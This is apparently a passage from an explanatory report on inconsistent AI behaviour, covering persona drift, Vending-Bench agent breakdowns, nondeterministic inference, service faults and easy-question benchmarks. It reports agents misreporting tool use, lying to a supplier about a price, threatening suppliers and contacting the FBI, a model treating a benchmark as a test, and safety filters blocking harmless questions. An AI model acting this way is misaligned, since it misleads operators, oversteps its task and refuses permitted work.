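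Restating the whole persona only slowed the drift. Each reminder stayed in the context for just one reply, so the limited effect doesn't show that fading instructions are a minor cause. Ratings mostly held steady over stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches without one.

A reminder's effect can last longer when the reminder stays in the context. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens into coding sessions. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of a brief answer. Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the score was still close to the maximum about 100 messages later. Repeating the session's original goal had a weaker effect that faded.

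An equally short exchange about converting kilometres to metres raised the score to 2.00, so part of the recovery was unrelated to persona. Perhaps any brief, businesslike exchange leads the model to continue in that style. The rest of the recovery may overstate the persona reminder's effect, because the test questions were about preferences and the reminder had just stated that the model had none. On other formatting tasks, the reminder helped no more than the unit conversions did.

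For the concert organiser, the most promising reminder would name the change: "Your replies have become long and full of praise, so please go back to two or three plain sentences." Repeating the original request for a neutral tone might also help, but the assistant would have to work out what had gone wrong.

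## Other causes of inconsistent behaviour

Some failures can look like forgetting to a user but have other causes. An agent can make serious mistakes by misreading one email, even when it has all the facts it needs. A model's answers can also change because its server is busy, or because the service has sent a request to the wrong machine.

### A vending machine business that falls apart

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine models as agents running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It searched the web for suppliers, ordered by email, set prices and told a second agent when to restock the machine. Software simulated the suppliers' replies and the customers' purchases.

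The researchers ran each model five times, with up to 2,000 messages per run. A run typically used about 25 million tokens, but the agent's context held only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. The agent could save notes and look them up later.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

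Most breakdowns began when the agent told its helper to stock goods on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods arrived later that day, so the restocking failed. The agent could have waited or checked again, but Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action and shortened the deadline from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini wrote for about 1,300 messages that it was using its tools but did not call them.

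These agents had misunderstood the delivery email and then filled their context with messages about failure. An early wrong answer leads to further errors in a similar way, though Backlund and Petersson didn't test whether removing those messages would help. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after the agent noticed the date on an email and tried restocking again.

### Whether full memory caused the breakdowns

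Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token memory filled. These are six of the nine averages:

| Model | Sales stopped | Memory full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | day 86 | day 52 |
| GPT-4o | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | day 35 | day 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 25 | day 111 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 8 | day 32 |

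The correlation across all nine models was only 0.167, and the researchers concluded that the breakdowns didn't seem to come from memory limits. The comparison is too weak to support this, because the correlation rises to 0.81 when Gemini 2.0 Pro is excluded. That figure could also be misleading, since a model that uses fewer tokens per simulated day will tend to reach both points later.

The timing also fits more than one explanation. Seven of the nine models stopped selling 2 to 51 days after their memory had filled. The context had stopped growing by then, which is evidence against a growing context as the cause of the breakdowns. But the agents had also begun to lose old text, so a delay would be expected if lost information were the cause.

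Varying the memory size is a better way to test whether lost text causes the inconsistency. Researchers gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with a larger memory. If lost text were the main problem, more memory should have helped. But results varied so much between runs that five runs per setting are too few to be sure.

### How newer models run the business

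Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version in which the simulation lasts a year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final bank balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

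The best models generally used their tools at a steady rate all year, even though a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, far more than any of these models can hold in context. A very long task therefore doesn't have to end in a breakdown. There is still plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

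*AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The agents' messages reveal more. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told another supplier, thirteen steps later, that it was paying $1.00. That was the discounted price the first supplier had refused, so the false claim may not have been a simple memory error. Andon Labs says models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the context or the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose.

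A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. It treated a supplier's closure as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It ranked twelfth. Knowledge from the training data may have made the agent less effective.

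### Different answers with random sampling switched off

Setting the temperature to zero turns off random sampling, but the same input can still produce different replies. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines investigated the cause in 2025.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can affect the result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives this example:

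(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to 10²⁰ that rounding removes it.

A model can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the number of requests that a server processes together, called the batch size, changes with demand. A different batch size can change how the server groups its additions, which slightly alters the model's probabilities. Other people's requests can therefore affect a user's answer, even though their text is never part of that user's context. A common explanation used to be that a chip's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes researchers who found that a model's calculations usually contain no step where this order would affect the result.

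The change is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can reverse their order, and every later token then builds on a different choice. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. When the researchers used calculations that give the same result at any batch size, all the outputs matched. Morph, which sells a code-editing service, reports an overhead of about 34 percent.

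A rounding difference could easily change which birthday a model guesses when many dates have nearly equal probabilities, but it would rarely change the answer when one date has a probability of 90 percent.

### Faults in the service around the model

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults that had made Claude's replies worse during August and early September. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

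The routing was also "sticky", so later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A good conversation could have suddenly got worse and stayed worse, as if the model had lost track of the context. Starting a new conversation might have led to a different server and better replies, which would have seemed to confirm that the conversation's length was the cause.

Another fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so English replies could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. The third fault affected the software that finds the most likely tokens. At certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

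Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

A service can also lose the conversation history. If one of Anthropic's message threads reached its five-minute limit and the application started a new one with only the user's latest message, the assistant would have no record of the earlier conversation, even though that conversation would easily have fitted in the context window. To the user, the assistant would seem to have forgotten everything after a short break.

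A model can seem inconsistent because a different model is answering requests for it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its main results because the service had started sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A developer whose application still requested the old model could see the answers change in style or accuracy without having edited anything.

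Replaying a saved conversation can help separate these causes. If the replies are consistently better across several replays after a fault is fixed, the conversation's text alone can't explain the earlier failures. This works only if the developer recorded exactly what the application sent and which model replied.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and at least three-quarters of people had solved the original question in each group. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were written.

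Each model answered every question six times, without tools or earlier conversation. The researchers then estimated the chance that it would be right in all of 16 tries, four on each of the four questions in a group. This is a demanding standard. If a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth in five tries out of six, it is right in 23 of 24 tries, or 96 percent. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries on the fourth question contain no mistake, so its score for the group is 33 percent.

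These are five of the results, in percent:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right in all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 98.5 | 25.6 |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 tries had to be right.

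Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. One correct answer in 16 tries is weak evidence for that, since it could be a lucky guess. The pattern of errors is more convincing. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group of four questions, it usually still answered three of them correctly every time.

Only about half of the shortfall came from answers that varied between tries, and the rest came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, often while solving close variants. The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, with 78 errors in 108 tries, compared with a total of 11 errors on the other three. Some small detail must have made that variant harder, so repeating the question would often have produced the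 same wrong answer.

A few failures came from safety filters and output limits rather than from the model's answer. Safety filters blocked 1.6 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's replies to these harmless questions, which lowered its score for all 16 tries from 67.4 to 63 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering in 2 percent of its tries.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. An AI judge sorted the errors, and a second judge found almost the same share. The picture was in the context, but the models may have been unable to extract the relevant detail reliably, which is a different problem from failing to recall a fact.

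More reasoning did little to reduce these visual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its score for all 16 tries rose from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual questions. On mathematical and rule-following questions, it rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent, which suggests that the model could do those tasks but made avoidable mistakes without enough reasoning.

Models also answered text questions inconsistently, even though the questions were short and rarely depended on obscure facts. The nine best models were right in all 16 tries on 83 to 97 percent of the groups without pictures. In about 8 percent of all wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given. Smaller models also made slips while following simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132 such failures, the model worked out the right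 result step by step and then gave a different final answer.
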